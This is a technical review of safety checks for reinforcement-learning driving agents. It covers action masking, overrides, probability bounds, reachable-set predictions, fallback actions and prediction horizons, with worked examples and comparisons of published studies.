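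In 1,000 evaluation runs, the network trained to keep its distance aimed for the middle of a gap, while the one trained to avoid disturbance tended to pull in close behind the car that had just passed, which leaves the most room for the next driver. Both kept a larger average distance than an agent that chose at random among the permitted actions, though the second network's was only slightly larger.

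In this comparison, random choices among permitted actions show what the check achieves alone, and any further improvement comes from learning. Isele and colleagues also tested the rule-only driver with larger and larger safety margins, and it did much worse than the trained networks. With a fixed margin, the driver rejects the same gap whether or not another will follow soon. The trained network often let a car pass in sparse traffic, where waiting adds little delay, and went at the first opportunity in dense traffic.

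They also tested the network trained to keep its distance, using a car with six laser scanners and three radars at a real T-junction in Mountain View, California. They do not report how many turns the car made or how close other cars came, so the trial shows that the system can run on a vehicle but gives little evidence of how safe it is on one.

### What the probability bound guarantees

A car may leave its predicted region, but Isele and colleagues derive a limit on how often this happens. They start from Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity with any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1/k². A car that is further away than predicted is no danger, so they count only errors that bring the car closer and halve the limit to 1/(2k²). Halving is correct only if errors in both directions are equally likely. Without that assumption,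 the one-sided limit is 1/(1 + k²), almost twice as large.

In their example, a car's position varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The driver's deliberate control accounts for 4 metres and random noise for 3, which combine as 4² + 3² = 5². The safety margin is three times the total standard deviation, or 15 metres. They also assume that drivers want to avoid a crash and adjust by two control standard deviations, or 8 metres. The formula adds these 8 metres to the margin, so noise would have to push the car 23 metres in the wrong direction before it left the region. That is about 7.6 noise standard deviations, and the limit is

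1/(2 × 7.6²) ≈ 0.9% per vehicle

This figure depends heavily on the other driver's help. If the driver makes no adjustment, only 15 metres of noise, or five standard deviations, is enough, and the limit rises to 2%. If the driver adjusts by 8 metres in the wrong direction, for example by speeding up to close the gap, 7 metres of noise is enough and the limit is about 9%.

The limits for several vehicles add up, so five vehicles under the original assumptions have a combined limit of about 4.3%. Making the limit very small is impractical, because a limit of one in a million for a single vehicle would require 707 standard deviations of the noise as room, which is more than two kilometres.

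The training record looks far better than this. If one vehicle per run had a 0.9% chance of leaving its region, about 170 departures would be expected in 20,000 runs, yet there were no collisions. Much of the difference comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold even for the least favourable distribution. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 7.6 standard deviations would be around one in a hundred trillion. Isele and colleagues could not use that figure because their bound concerns the largest error along the whole path, and the largest of many normal errors is not normally distributed.

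A road user that leaves the region also does not necessarily cause a collision. The ego vehicle would have to be right next to the region at that moment, and the bound does not account for any evasive action by the ego vehicle. The target margin in the experiments was six standard deviations, twice that of the worked example, and the simulated drivers were never malicious.

Zero collisions in 20,000 runs is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in 6,700 runs, and this result applies only to drivers like those in the simulator. The bound is much looser, but it applies to any drivers whose errors have the assumed spread.

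### Three ways to predict the other vehicles

The steps of the check stay the same if another prediction replaces the constant-velocity one. The main alternatives are learned forecasts, in which a neural network trained on recorded traffic estimates what each driver will do, and reachable sets, which contain every position that a vehicle could occupy. The choice of prediction can determine which actions are available to the agent. The table compares different predictions for the invented junction example, with 2 metres of detection error in every row except the first.

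| Prediction for the approaching car | Earliest arrival | Permitted accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, no margin | 6.0 s | 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² |
| Constant velocity, growing margin | 5.4 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| Learned forecast that the driver will slow down at 1 m/s² | 8.5 s | all three |
| Reachable set, acceleration up to 8 m/s² | 3.0 s | none |
| Same reachable set, but speed never above 16 m/s | 4.9 s | 1.5 m/s² |

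The learned forecast permits the most actions, and it is useful if the other driver slows down. If the other driver holds the same speed, the slowest turn ends in a collision. The reachable set is safe in either case, but it rules out the turn unless the designer adds a limit on the other car's speed. That limit is a traffic rule, and the check then relies on the other driver following it to within about 20%.

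#### Learned forecasts

Unlike a constant-velocity prediction, a learned forecast can anticipate a lane change before the car has moved sideways. In *Prediction Based Decision Making for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yildirim, Mozaffari and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate whether each of six surrounding cars would change lane within five seconds, and when. They included these estimates in the agent's state, so the agent could learn to use them but could still choose any action.

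Their simulator replayed recorded traffic from a German motorway. Averaged over five versions of the deep Q-network, the number of collisions fell from 12.7 to 11.7 with the forecasts, and to 11.1 when the agent received the cars' actual future lane changes from the recording. The latter is a reduction of about 13%, although Yildirim and colleagues state 15.51% because they mostly divide by the lower number. The recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle and sometimes drove into it, so no agent could have avoided every collision. Still, even perfect information about lane changes prevented only a small share of collisions when the agent remained free to choose dangerous actions.

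In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an optimiser adjusts the path that a learned planner proposes and produces several candidates. An overlap test then discards every candidate that comes too close to the predicted outline of another vehicle. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, even though the average share of a route that the vehicle completed rose from 56% to 72%. These results are for the whole system, so it is unclear how much the overlap test contributed.

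More accurate forecasts do not always lead to better driving. *Closing the Loop* (2025) compared simple motion models and learned predictors in simulation with two planners. The simple models did best with one planner and the learned predictors with the other, more sophisticated one. In situations chosen for their heavy interaction, the learned predictors also became noticeably less accurate once a simulated vehicle was driving among the other cars.

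A predictor's computing speed also matters. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) varied how often the system had to make a new decision. At 30 decisions per second, the fastest predictors led to the best driving, whatever their accuracy. At three per second, assuming constant acceleration beat assuming constant velocity, and at one per second, a neural network also beat constant velocity. The tactical agents described here decide between one and five times per second, so they have time for more than the simplest forecast, although a check has to test several actions in that time. Both studies used conventional planners, so their results apply only indirectly to learning agents.

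#### Reachable sets

A check that relies on constant-velocity or learned forecasts may permit a collision if another driver doesn't move as forecast. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) therefore describes the guarantees of Isele and colleagues as probabilistic. It contrasts them with the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020), which computes the worst case.

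A worst-case prediction has to cover full braking and full acceleration, so the set of positions another vehicle could reach grows quickly. If a car can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², it could be 4 metres ahead of or behind its constant-velocity position after one second, 16 metres after two and 36 metres after three. Computing the exact set for a realistic vehicle is impossible, so programs calculate a somewhat larger one, which keeps the prediction safe but makes it more cautious. The set becomes smaller if other road users are assumed to obey traffic rules, such as not driving backwards on a motorway.

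Krasowski and colleagues applied this to an agent that must reach a goal area on a motorway. The agent can change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. For each option, a planner generates possible paths of up to 2.7 seconds, and the check compares the space the ego vehicle would occupy with the reachable sets of the surrounding cars. The check also adds full braking to the end of every path. The vehicle never carries out this braking, but it is used to confirm that the path ends in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe. If no path passes, a cruise controller with its own safety proof takes over.

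The tests used drone recordings of German motorways. In each recording, the agent replaced one car and had to drive from where that car started to where it finished about 12 seconds later. The agents used two kinds of neural network, one with memory and one without, and each kind was trained both with and without the check.

| Agent | Collisions caused in test runs | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Without check, no memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
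| Without check, with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| With check, no memory | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| With check, with memory | 0.0% | 87.5% |

The agents with the check caused no collisions in training either. These figures exclude collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as a recorded car driving into it from behind. The exclusion is reasonable because recorded traffic cannot react to the ego vehicle, but a zero does not mean that no collisions occurred.

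The check also shaped what the agents learned. The agents that had trained with it crashed in 23% and 27% of test runs when Krasowski and colleagues switched it off. They had never experienced a dangerous situation, so they had not learned to avoid one. The agents that had trained without the check caused no collisions once it was switched on, and they reached the goal in 87% of runs. So the check itself kept the agents safe in the final test, however they had trained.

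Computing the sets made training take 16 times as long. Agents with the check needed one million training steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112. The guarantee also fails if the assumed physical limits are too low, because a real car can then leave its reachable set. Limits that are too high make the sets fill the road, so the agent can hardly move. Krasowski and colleagues saw this kind of cautious driving in dense traffic.

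Junctions make the problem worse, because a crossing takes longer than a lane change and the sets keep growing. In Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, the check lets the ego vehicle enter the shared area of a junction only if it can leave before any other car could get there. Every planned path ends with an emergency manoeuvre, in which the vehicle either brakes to a standstill or accelerates out of the junction and then brakes. At three junctions in Aachen, the agent with the check caused no collisions but reached its goal in only 25% to 30% of test runs. An agent without the check reached its goal in 44% to 75% of runs and collided in 1.4% to 7.2%.

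The two halves of the check were also tested separately. With only the test for lanes and following distances, the agent reached its goal more often than the unchecked agent at two of the three junctions, but it still caused collisions in 1.9% to 4.6% of runs. With only the test for the junction area, collisions happened at least as often as with no check at two of the three junctions. Collisions fell to zero only when both tests were used, and the junction test appears to account for most of the drop in how often the agent reached its goal.

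### Two predictions in the same check

The studies so far use different tasks, simulators and agents, so comparing them cannot show how much the prediction itself matters. *SanDRA* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it runs the same check with constant-velocity predictions and with reachable sets. The decisions come from GPT-4o, a large language model that reads a written description of the traffic and ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane".

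The check also computes a reachable set for the ego vehicle, which contains all the states it can reach while carrying out the proposed actions and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. If this set becomes empty, the vehicle cannot carry out the proposal safely, and the check moves on to the next one. In one test, the user asked the model to "drive faster" on the approach to a junction. The model's first choice was to accelerate and move into the right lane, but the set was empty after 2.4 seconds because the car ahead could block all the remaining space. The second choice also failed, and the third, slowing down in the same lane, passed.

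An empty set proves that a proposed action is unsafe. Because the program calculates a set somewhat larger than the true one, a non-empty set is slightly weaker evidence that the action is safe, so the system always keeps an emergency plan ready.

The comparison used a highway simulator, with 30 runs at each of three traffic levels. The reference was DiLu, a language-model driver without a formal check. Distances are for runs without a collision.

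| Check | Runs without a collision | Distance covered | Steps with an emergency action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DiLu) | 67 of 90 | 95–117 m | – |
| Constant velocity | 72 of 90 | 94–114 m | 6.5–7.3% |
| Reachable sets | 90 of 90 | 86–114 m | 3.8–7.9% |
| Constant velocity and traffic rules | 89 of 90 | 68–84 m | 25–26% |
| Reachable sets and traffic rules | 90 of 90 | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

With constant-velocity predictions alone, one run in five ended in a collision. The main danger was sudden braking by the car ahead, which a constant-velocity prediction rules out by assumption. Adding traffic rules prevented nearly all of these collisions because the rules require a safe distance that allows for sudden braking. A simple prediction can therefore be adequate for following another car if a worst-case rule covers the prediction's main weakness.

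The reachable sets reduced the distance driven only slightly in light traffic and by about 12% in the densest setting with five lanes. They also made the ride rougher. The vehicle complied with the rule against unnecessary hard braking for about 14 to 16 of the 30 steps in a run, compared with 20 to 22 under constant-velocity predictions. The traffic rules reduced the distance much more, partly because many runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake first.

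The two predictions also covered different lengths of time, 3 seconds for constant velocity and 1.6 seconds for the reachable sets. The system assumes that other cars can accelerate at up to 12 m/s², so a set extends 15 metres in each direction after 1.6 seconds and 54 metres after 3. A longer horizon would therefore have ruled out far more actions. But a fast vehicle cannot stop within 1.6 seconds, so the emergency plan is essential.

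Checking took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to respond. Checking was much faster than one might expect from the training times of Krasowski and colleagues, and fast enough for an agent that decides five times a second. The computers and tasks were different, but the computing time for reachable sets no longer seems to be the main obstacle to using them.

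## Building the constraint into training and driving

A safety check can act at three points. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. An override lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if the check forbids it. A designer can also train the agent without any check and add one only when the trained agent drives. The test for danger can be the same in all three cases, but the agent collects different experience and so learns different values for its actions.

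### Masking the choice

If A(s) is the set of actions that the check allows in state s, a masked agent chooses

a = argmax Q(s,a), with a in A(s)

When the agent explores at random, it also draws only from A(s). Mukadam and colleagues (2017) called their version of this Q-masking in their work on lane changing. *A New Approach for Tactical Decision Making in Lane Changing* (Yavas, Kumbasar and Ure, 2020) criticises that work for lacking a fair baseline and using a very simple simulator, so Mukadam and colleagues' design has been more useful to later researchers than their results.

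The rule mask of Niu and colleagues instead tests the agent's actions in descending order of value and stops at the first permitted one, so the vehicle does exactly what it would do under the formula above. According to Yavas and colleagues, the check of Mirchevska and colleagues also tests actions in this order.

An override with a fixed replacement can lead to a different action than a mask. Suppose the check forbids changing left, and the agent values keeping its lane at 6.4 and braking at 3.0. With a mask, the vehicle keeps its lane. With an override that replaces any forbidden action with braking, the vehicle brakes if the agent proposes changing left. When the agent explores by choosing at random, it takes each of the two permitted actions half the time under the mask. Under the override, the vehicle brakes two times out of three, so the agent gathers less experience of keeping its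 lane.

Some agents learn a probability for each action instead of a value. For these agents, the mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. If the agent would move to the left lane with probability 0.5, keep its lane with 0.3 and brake with 0.2, a ban on moving left changes these probabilities to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

The mask should leave the list of actions unchanged. Delavari and colleagues explain why using the example of an agent that chooses among numbered steering positions. If the program shortened the list at each step, action 0 could mean a steering value of −0.2 at one moment and 0.3 at the next, and the agent could not learn what action 0 does.

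The meaning of an action can also change while the vehicle carries it out. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, by Liu, Hou and colleagues, gives the example of a car changing lanes to the right. Once the car crosses the lane marking, "change right" refers to the next lane over. Their agent therefore issues the command once, followed by empty actions for several steps while the lower-level controller completes the manoeuvre. During those steps the agent cannot react to new events. A check that runs only when the agent chooses an action would also miss a car that appears halfway through the lane change, so the check has to run throughout the manoeuvre.

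### Masking the learning target

Masking the choice is not enough if the agent learns by Q-learning, because its learning target includes the value of the best action in the next state. If the check will forbid that action, the target has to leave it out:

target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), with a′ in A(s′)

Suppose the reward is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.95. In the next state, the network assigns 8.1 to changing left, 6.4 to keeping the lane and 3.0 to braking, and the check forbids changing left.

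- With the mask, the target is 0.5 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.58.
- Without it, the target is 0.5 + 0.95 × 8.1 = 8.20.

The higher target credits the agent for reaching a position where it could change left, although it will never be allowed to do so there. Experience cannot correct the estimate of 8.1, because the agent never changes left in that state and so never observes the resulting reward. The network produced that estimate by generalising from similar states where changing left was permitted and worked well.

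Such an error can change what the vehicle does. Suppose the agent can also brake early and slip in behind another car, which is worth 7.2. The masked target values driving on at 6.58, so the agent brakes. The unmasked target values driving on at 8.20, so the agent drives on and ends up next to a lane it cannot enter. The error also spreads to earlier states. An overestimate of 1.7 in one state adds 1.62 to the target one step earlier, and still adds about 1.0 ten steps earlier if the agent's preferred route leads to that state.

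The program has to store the set A(s′) with each experience. A deep Q-network learns from a memory of old decisions, and the predictions used to compute the original mask may no longer be available when it revisits one.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, mask forbidden actions when the agent chooses, both during and after training. They argue that the values still converge in the states the agent is allowed to visit. That is true only if the learning target also excludes forbidden actions, because otherwise the value of a permitted state can depend on the untrained value of a forbidden action in the next state. The learning equation in their paper takes the usual maximum over all actions.

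### Masks and learning speed

Designers also use masks to speed up training, since the agent has fewer actions to try. Delavari and colleagues tested this in 2025 in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Their agent learns action probabilities and controls steering and throttle directly, so it works below the tactical level. Combining 11 steering positions with two throttle settings gives 22 possible actions. The mask allows only steering positions within two places of the current one, which usually leaves 10 actions.

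They compared this mask with a fixed list of 10 actions and with a relative list, in which the agent chooses how much to change the current steering. The table shows how long each version took to reach 60% of the highest reward any version achieved. The number of completed test runs follows from the success rates they report for each type of route.

| Action list | Training steps to target | Test runs completed |
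|---|---|---|
| Full list | 1.88 million | 35 of 55 |
| Full list with mask | 2.75 million | 35 of 55 |
| Fixed short list | 1.41 million | 35 of 55 |
| Relative steering, same range | 1.02 million | 43 of 55 |
| Relative steering, wider range | 1.66 million | 20 of 55 |

The masked agent was the slowest of the five and completed no more runs than the agent with the full list. However, it drove more steadily, and on straight routes it stayed less than half as far from the centre of the lane. Delavari and colleagues conclude that dynamic masking is among the best compromises, but their figures support relative steering with the narrower range much more strongly.

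None of these differences is well established. The 55 test runs cover only 11 routes, five times each, and the agents always took their most probable action. Most success rates are consistent with an agent either always completing a given route or always failing it, so the runs amount to little more than 11 separate tests. The paper also does not report repeated training runs.

The mask in this study prevents abrupt steering, not collisions. A mask that prevents collisions can also speed up training by avoiding the crashes that often end an untrained agent's runs. Yavas and colleagues give this as a reason for their own faster training. A mask's effect on learning speed probably depends on which actions it removes, and a designer who wants faster training could also consider a simpler list of actions.

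### What to record after an override

When an override replaces the agent's proposed action, the program has to decide whether to store that action or the one the vehicle carried out. A mask avoids this problem. Suppose the agent proposes moving to the left lane, but the check makes it keep its lane. The reward is 0.5, and the best permitted action in the next state is worth 6.4.

| Stored experience | What the agent learns |
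|---|---|
| Proposed action | Changing left is worth 6.58 |
| Executed action | Keeping the lane is worth 6.58 |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 1 | Changing left is worth 5.58 |

Storing the proposed action teaches the agent that proposing a lane change here has the same result as keeping its lane, which is true as long as the check stays on. It also corrects the unmasked learning target, because the estimate for changing left falls from 8.1 to the value of what will actually happen. But the agent has no reason to stop proposing the lane change, and its estimate contains no information about the danger.

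A designer can create this kind of record by accident. Niu and colleagues left collision avoidance during lane changes to the Sumo simulator, whose built-in safety checks block dangerous manoeuvres. If the program stores the agent's order whenever Sumo blocks it, the agent learns that dangerous orders do no harm, but a real vehicle has no such protection unless an engineer builds it.

Storing the executed action gives the agent accurate information about keeping its lane but none about changing left. The estimate stays at 8.1, so the agent will probably propose the same lane change next time, and the learning target needs a mask. This record suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent did not choose. It is less suitable for the algorithm that Delavari and colleagues use, because each update depends on how likely the agent was to choose the recorded action.

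The penalty gives the agent a reason to propose something else. The vehicle does the same thing whether the agent proposes changing left or keeping its lane, so the values of the two proposals differ by exactly the penalty. Even a small penalty is therefore enough to give keeping the lane the higher value, which is an advantage over penalties for collisions.

It can also make the agent too cautious if the agent cannot predict when the check will reject an action. Suppose a lane change earns a reward of 0.3 when the check permits it and −1 when the check rejects it, and that the check rejects 40% of lane changes in situations that look the same to the agent. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.22, so the agent learns never to propose one. A check with a hidden timer, such as the one for recent cut-ins, could cause this.

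#### A penalty for rejected proposals

Yavas and colleagues chose to penalize the agent each time the check rejects its action. The agent drives on a highway with three or four lanes and decides whether to change lane, while the Intelligent Driver Model controls its speed. Every run begins with a slower vehicle in front. The agent earns 100 for reaching its desired speed of 25 m/s, loses 100 for a collision, and loses 1 for each lane change. The check rejects and replaces only obvious mistakes, such as moving into an occupied lane, and the agent loses 1 for each rejection.

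They compared agents with and without this check over 1,000 test runs. The easier setting had eight other cars with identical drivers. The harder one had 20 cars with varied drivers and added noise to the ego vehicle's measurements. A run counted as solved if the ego vehicle reached its desired speed.

| Agent | Solved, easier setting | Solved, harder setting | Training steps until reward settled |
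|---|---|---|---|
| Without check | 96% | 82% | 1 million in both |
| With check and penalty | 99% | 92% | 200,000 and 250,000 |
| Best hand-written driver | 95% | 81% | – |

In the harder setting, the agent with the check had less than half the share of unsolved runs and needed only a quarter of the training steps. The comparison does not show how much of this came from the penalty, because every agent with the check also had the penalty. Yavas and colleagues also describe the better agent in the harder setting as including a blind-spot sensor. If the sensor's reading was part of the state, the agent had extra information in addition to the check.

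#### A rejected lane change becomes lane keeping

In *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) overrode dangerous lane changes but did not penalize the agent for proposing them. Their check compares the ego vehicle's planned path with constant-velocity predictions for the cars in the new lane. If the distance falls below a threshold at any moment, the check keeps the vehicle in its lane. The agent also cannot leave the three permitted lanes, but it receives a penalty of 5 for trying.

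The agent trained for 100 laps of a simulated highway almost seven kilometres long, with up to 12 other cars. One lap took about six minutes. Wang and colleagues then tested each driver for only ten laps.

| Driver | Average speed | Lane changes per lap | Laps without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices, with check | 44.6 mph | 152.6 | 6 of 10 |
| Hand-written rules | 45.2 mph | 8.4 | 6 of 10 |
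| Deep Q-network | 46.2 mph | 37.4 | 2 of 10 |
| Deep Q-network with check | 47.0 mph | 8.8 | 8 of 10 |

If the check made no difference, a gap as large as eight laps to two would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The gap between eight and six could easily be due to chance. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%, so these laps are weak evidence of how safe the agent is. The agent with the check still collided on two of its ten laps, although Wang and colleagues wrote that they added the check to ensure "absolute security".

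It is also unclear what they compared. They state that all four drivers used the same component to correct dangerous decisions, so the plain deep Q-network would have had the check too. The difference might then come from training, but they do not explain how. They do not specify which action the program stored after the check cancelled a decision. This matters because their learning target takes the maximum over all actions. If the program stored only the executed action, the target would count the value of lane changes that the check would cancel.

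### Using the check only when driving

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the agent trains without rules and a mask filters its choices afterwards. The agent drives in simulated city traffic with 32 other vehicles, two-way roads and traffic lights. It chooses lanes, while a conventional planner controls speed and has some safety functions of its own.

They tried two sets of rules. The first forbids changing lane while the vehicle is moving slowly in the lane that leads to its destination. The second adds a ban on entering the cycle lane or the lane for oncoming traffic. They trained each version ten times and tested it in the same 100 simulated runs, each on one of 20 routes. The figures are medians.

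| Mask when driving | Runs completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 5.97 |
| First set of rules | 84.5% | 6.05 |
| Second set of rules | 90.0% | 5.88 |
| First set, more frequent decisions | 86.0% | 5.95 |
| Second set, more frequent decisions | 90.5% | 6.11 |

The first set gained one or two runs in a hundred, which could be chance, while the second gained seven. The vehicle was slower under the stricter rules, which Liu and colleagues see as a trade-off between safety and speed. But when the agent could decide more often while keeping its lane, it was faster under those rules, so it is not well established that stricter rules slow the vehicle.

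These rules needed less tuning than penalties did. During training, Liu and colleagues penalized the vehicle for entering the cycle lane or the oncoming lane, and increased the penalty with the time it spent there so that it could still overtake briefly. When they replaced this with a constant penalty of 1, the vehicle completed 82% of runs but drove more slowly, at 5.50. With a constant penalty of 0.1, it completed only 29.5%.

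An agent that trains without the check experiences crashes in simulation and learns to avoid them, so the check only has to catch its remaining mistakes. The drawback is that its values are based on being able to use every action. Liu's agent learned that it could pass slow vehicles in the oncoming lane. The second set of rules prevents this, but the agent may still drive up behind slow vehicles as if it could pass them. The same kind of error occurs in the worked example, where the estimate of 8.1 was right for the agent in training but became wrong when the designer switched on the check.

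### Removing or loosening a mask

An agent that trained behind a mask is not safe without it. In the worked example, the network still assigns changing left a value of 8.1, the highest of any action. The mask blocks this forbidden lane change, but the agent will choose it once the designer removes the mask. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's values are inaccurate in states it avoided during training. This is probably much of the reason that agents trained behind Krasowski and colleagues' check crashed in about a quarter of test runs when it was switched off.

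Loosening a mask causes a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose the agent trained with a safe distance of 45 metres to the car behind, and the designer then reduces it to 35. The agent has never changed lane with a gap between 35 and 45 metres, so its values for doing so are guesses. It needs more training in simulation with the new limit before it uses that limit to drive. Tightening the mask is less dangerous, but the old values still include expected rewards from manoeuvres that are no longer available.

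A penalty for rejected proposals offers some protection because the agent learns to rank those actions lower, but the protection is weak. In the earlier example, changing left still has a value of 5.58 after the penalty, which reflects a cancelled lane change rather than a crash. An error of little more than 1 in the network's estimates could make it the top-ranked action again. Yavas and colleagues report no test with the check switched off.

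### When the check forbids every action

Sometimes no action passes, such as when a car cuts in at close range or a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The vehicle still has to do something, so the designer needs a fallback action, but each of the usual ones is unsafe in some situations.

Isele and colleagues always allow *waiting*, which is safe while the vehicle is standing before a junction but dangerous once it has pulled out. If it stops in the path of a car 25 metres away travelling at 13.4 m/s, and the other driver takes one second to react, that driver has to brake at about 7.7 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

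Braking can prevent a collision ahead but cause one from behind. If two cars with equal brakes are travelling at 30 m/s and the second driver takes one second to react, the second car needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a crash when the first brakes fully. If the gap is only 15 metres, full braking leads to a crash, although gentle braking might not.

Wang and colleagues' fallback is to keep the lane, which is suitable when the lane change is the only danger. The fallback then relies on the speed controller to deal with the car ahead.

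*Following the car ahead* with a verified cruise controller, as in the motorway study by Krasowski and colleagues, is safe only if the gap is large enough when the controller takes over. When another car cuts in close, the gap is too small, and the vehicle is at risk until the controller has restored a safe gap.

Bouton and colleagues limit which actions a vehicle can take at a junction with one other car and a pedestrian. Before training, a program calculates the highest probability of avoiding a collision after each action in each state. The vehicle may take only actions whose probability is above a chosen threshold. If there are none, it takes the least dangerous action, the one with the highest probability. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and the vehicle is halfway across the other car's lane. If hard braking has a probability of 0.95, holding the speed 0.97 and accelerating 0.98, the vehicle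 accelerates, which a fixed rule to brake would have prevented. These probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the other road users, which Bouton and colleagues stress has to be conservative.

A more reliable approach is to make sure in advance that a fallback exists. Krasowski and colleagues do this by ending every planned path with full braking. If no action passes at the next step, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre it has already verified. This works only as long as the sensors have detected all other road users and each of them stays within its predicted region.

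The agent also has to learn from these moments, and the masked target does not cover them, because there is no maximum over an empty set. One solution is to count the whole fallback manoeuvre as a single long step. Suppose that the agent takes an action with a reward of 0.5 and reaches a state in which the check forbids everything. The fallback lasts three steps, each with a reward of 0.1, and the agent then regains control in a state worth 5.0. With a discount factor of 0.95, the target is

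0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.95² × 0.1 + 0.95³ × 0.1 + 0.95⁴ × 5.0 ≈ 4.84

This is well below the 6.58 from the earlier example, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which it runs out of options.

A simpler solution is to end the run and give the blocked state a value of zero. This discourages the agent from reaching that state if its other values are positive. But if every step gives a negative reward, as in a task that rewards only a quick finish, all other values may be negative. Zero is then the highest value available, and the agent learns to drive into situations where the check forbids every action.

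## Which unsafe behaviour the constraint stops and which gets through

A safety check stops only the hazards that its tests cover, and each test depends on an assumption that can fail on the road. The table matches six common hazards to tests.

| Hazard | Test that catches it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Compare the speed after the action with the limit | The stored limit is current |
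| Leaving the road | Look up whether the target lane exists and is open | The map is current and the ego vehicle knows which lane it is in |
| Tailgating | Compare the gap ahead with the safe distance | The braking rates and reaction time are realistic |
| Cutting in | Compare the gap behind with the safe distance for the following driver | That driver reacts as quickly as assumed |
| Changing into an occupied gap | Look for an overlap with cars in the new lane | The sensors detect the car alongside |
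| Turning across oncoming traffic | Compare the time needed to clear the junction with the other car's earliest arrival | The other car does not arrive sooner than predicted |

Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover four of these hazards with one highway check. It rejects any lane change off the edge of the road. For the cars around the ego vehicle, it requires

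d − T v > d_min

where d is the gap, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, T is a minimum time to collision and d_min is a minimum gap. With invented values of 2 seconds for T and 10 metres for d_min, a gap that closes at 5 m/s has to be longer than 20 metres. The check applies this test to the car ahead and, for a lane change, also to the cars in front and behind in the new lane. It keeps testing during the manoeuvre, and if a gap becomes too small, the ego vehicle steers back. This is safe only if its old lane is still free.

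This test allows some tailgating that a safe-distance requirement would rule out. If two cars both drive at 30 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the test accepts any gap over 10 metres. With equal brakes and a reaction time of half a second, the safe distance is 15 metres. A follower 11 metres behind would pass the test and still crash if the leader braked fully.

For turns across traffic, Krasowski and colleagues' junction check finds where the ego vehicle's lane crosses the lanes that each other vehicle could enter. Oncoming cars need no separate rule, because their lane crosses the path of a left turn. But the check considers only vehicles within 50 metres. A car just outside that radius at 60 km/h could arrive in about two seconds at the highest acceleration the check allows for, so a turn that takes longer than that would need a larger radius.

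### How a short forecast can leave no safe action

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 10/8 = 1.25 seconds and 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to stop. A check that simulates the next half second covers only 5 metres, so it can detect the obstacle too late for the vehicle to stop.

If the agent decides every 0.2 seconds and the obstacle is 8 metres away, the approach goes as follows:

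- At 8 metres, the forecast ends 3 metres short of the obstacle, and the check allows the ego vehicle to hold its speed.
- At 6 metres, the forecast still ends 1 metre short, so the check allows this again. Full braking can no longer prevent a collision.
- At 4 metres, the forecast finally shows the collision. The ego vehicle brakes fully and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s.

At 3 m/s, the same check is good enough because the car stops in under 0.4 seconds and under 0.6 metres, while the forecast covers 1.5 metres.

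For a vehicle that holds its speed v until the next decision and then brakes at rate b, the prediction horizon H has to satisfy

H ≥ v/(2b) + Δ

where Δ is the time between decisions. A half-second horizon with decisions every 0.2 seconds is therefore long enough up to 4.8 m/s, or 17 km/h. At 30 m/s, the horizon has to be at least 2.1 seconds. Whether the half-second forecast of Mokhtari and Wagner is sufficient depends on how fast the ego vehicle approaches.

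### Requiring a safe stop after every action

Lengthening the horizon solves the problem only up to a certain speed. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* instead requires every plan to end in an *invariably safe set*, a set of states from which a vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. A car that follows another at the safe distance is in such a state. Pek and Althoff introduced these sets in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*.

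In its simplest form, the check does the following for each action:

1. It simulates the action until the next decision.
2. It adds full braking to a standstill.
3. It permits the action only if the whole path, including the braking, is free of collisions.

Every permitted action therefore leaves the vehicle with a safe stop that it can use if no action passes at the next decision.

In the example, the ego vehicle would travel 2 metres if it held its speed for another 0.2 seconds, and then 6.25 metres while stopping. The total of 8.25 metres is more than the 8 metres available, so the check forbids holding the speed. The vehicle brakes immediately and stops 1.75 metres from the obstacle. The decision concerns only 0.2 seconds, but the forecast now covers 1.45 seconds and automatically gets longer at higher speeds.

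The argument holds only if the vehicle starts with a safe stop available, so Krasowski and colleagues left out recordings in which the ego vehicle could not stop safely from its starting state. They also start verifying the next actions at least 0.04 seconds before the current plan runs out, because the calculation has to finish in time.

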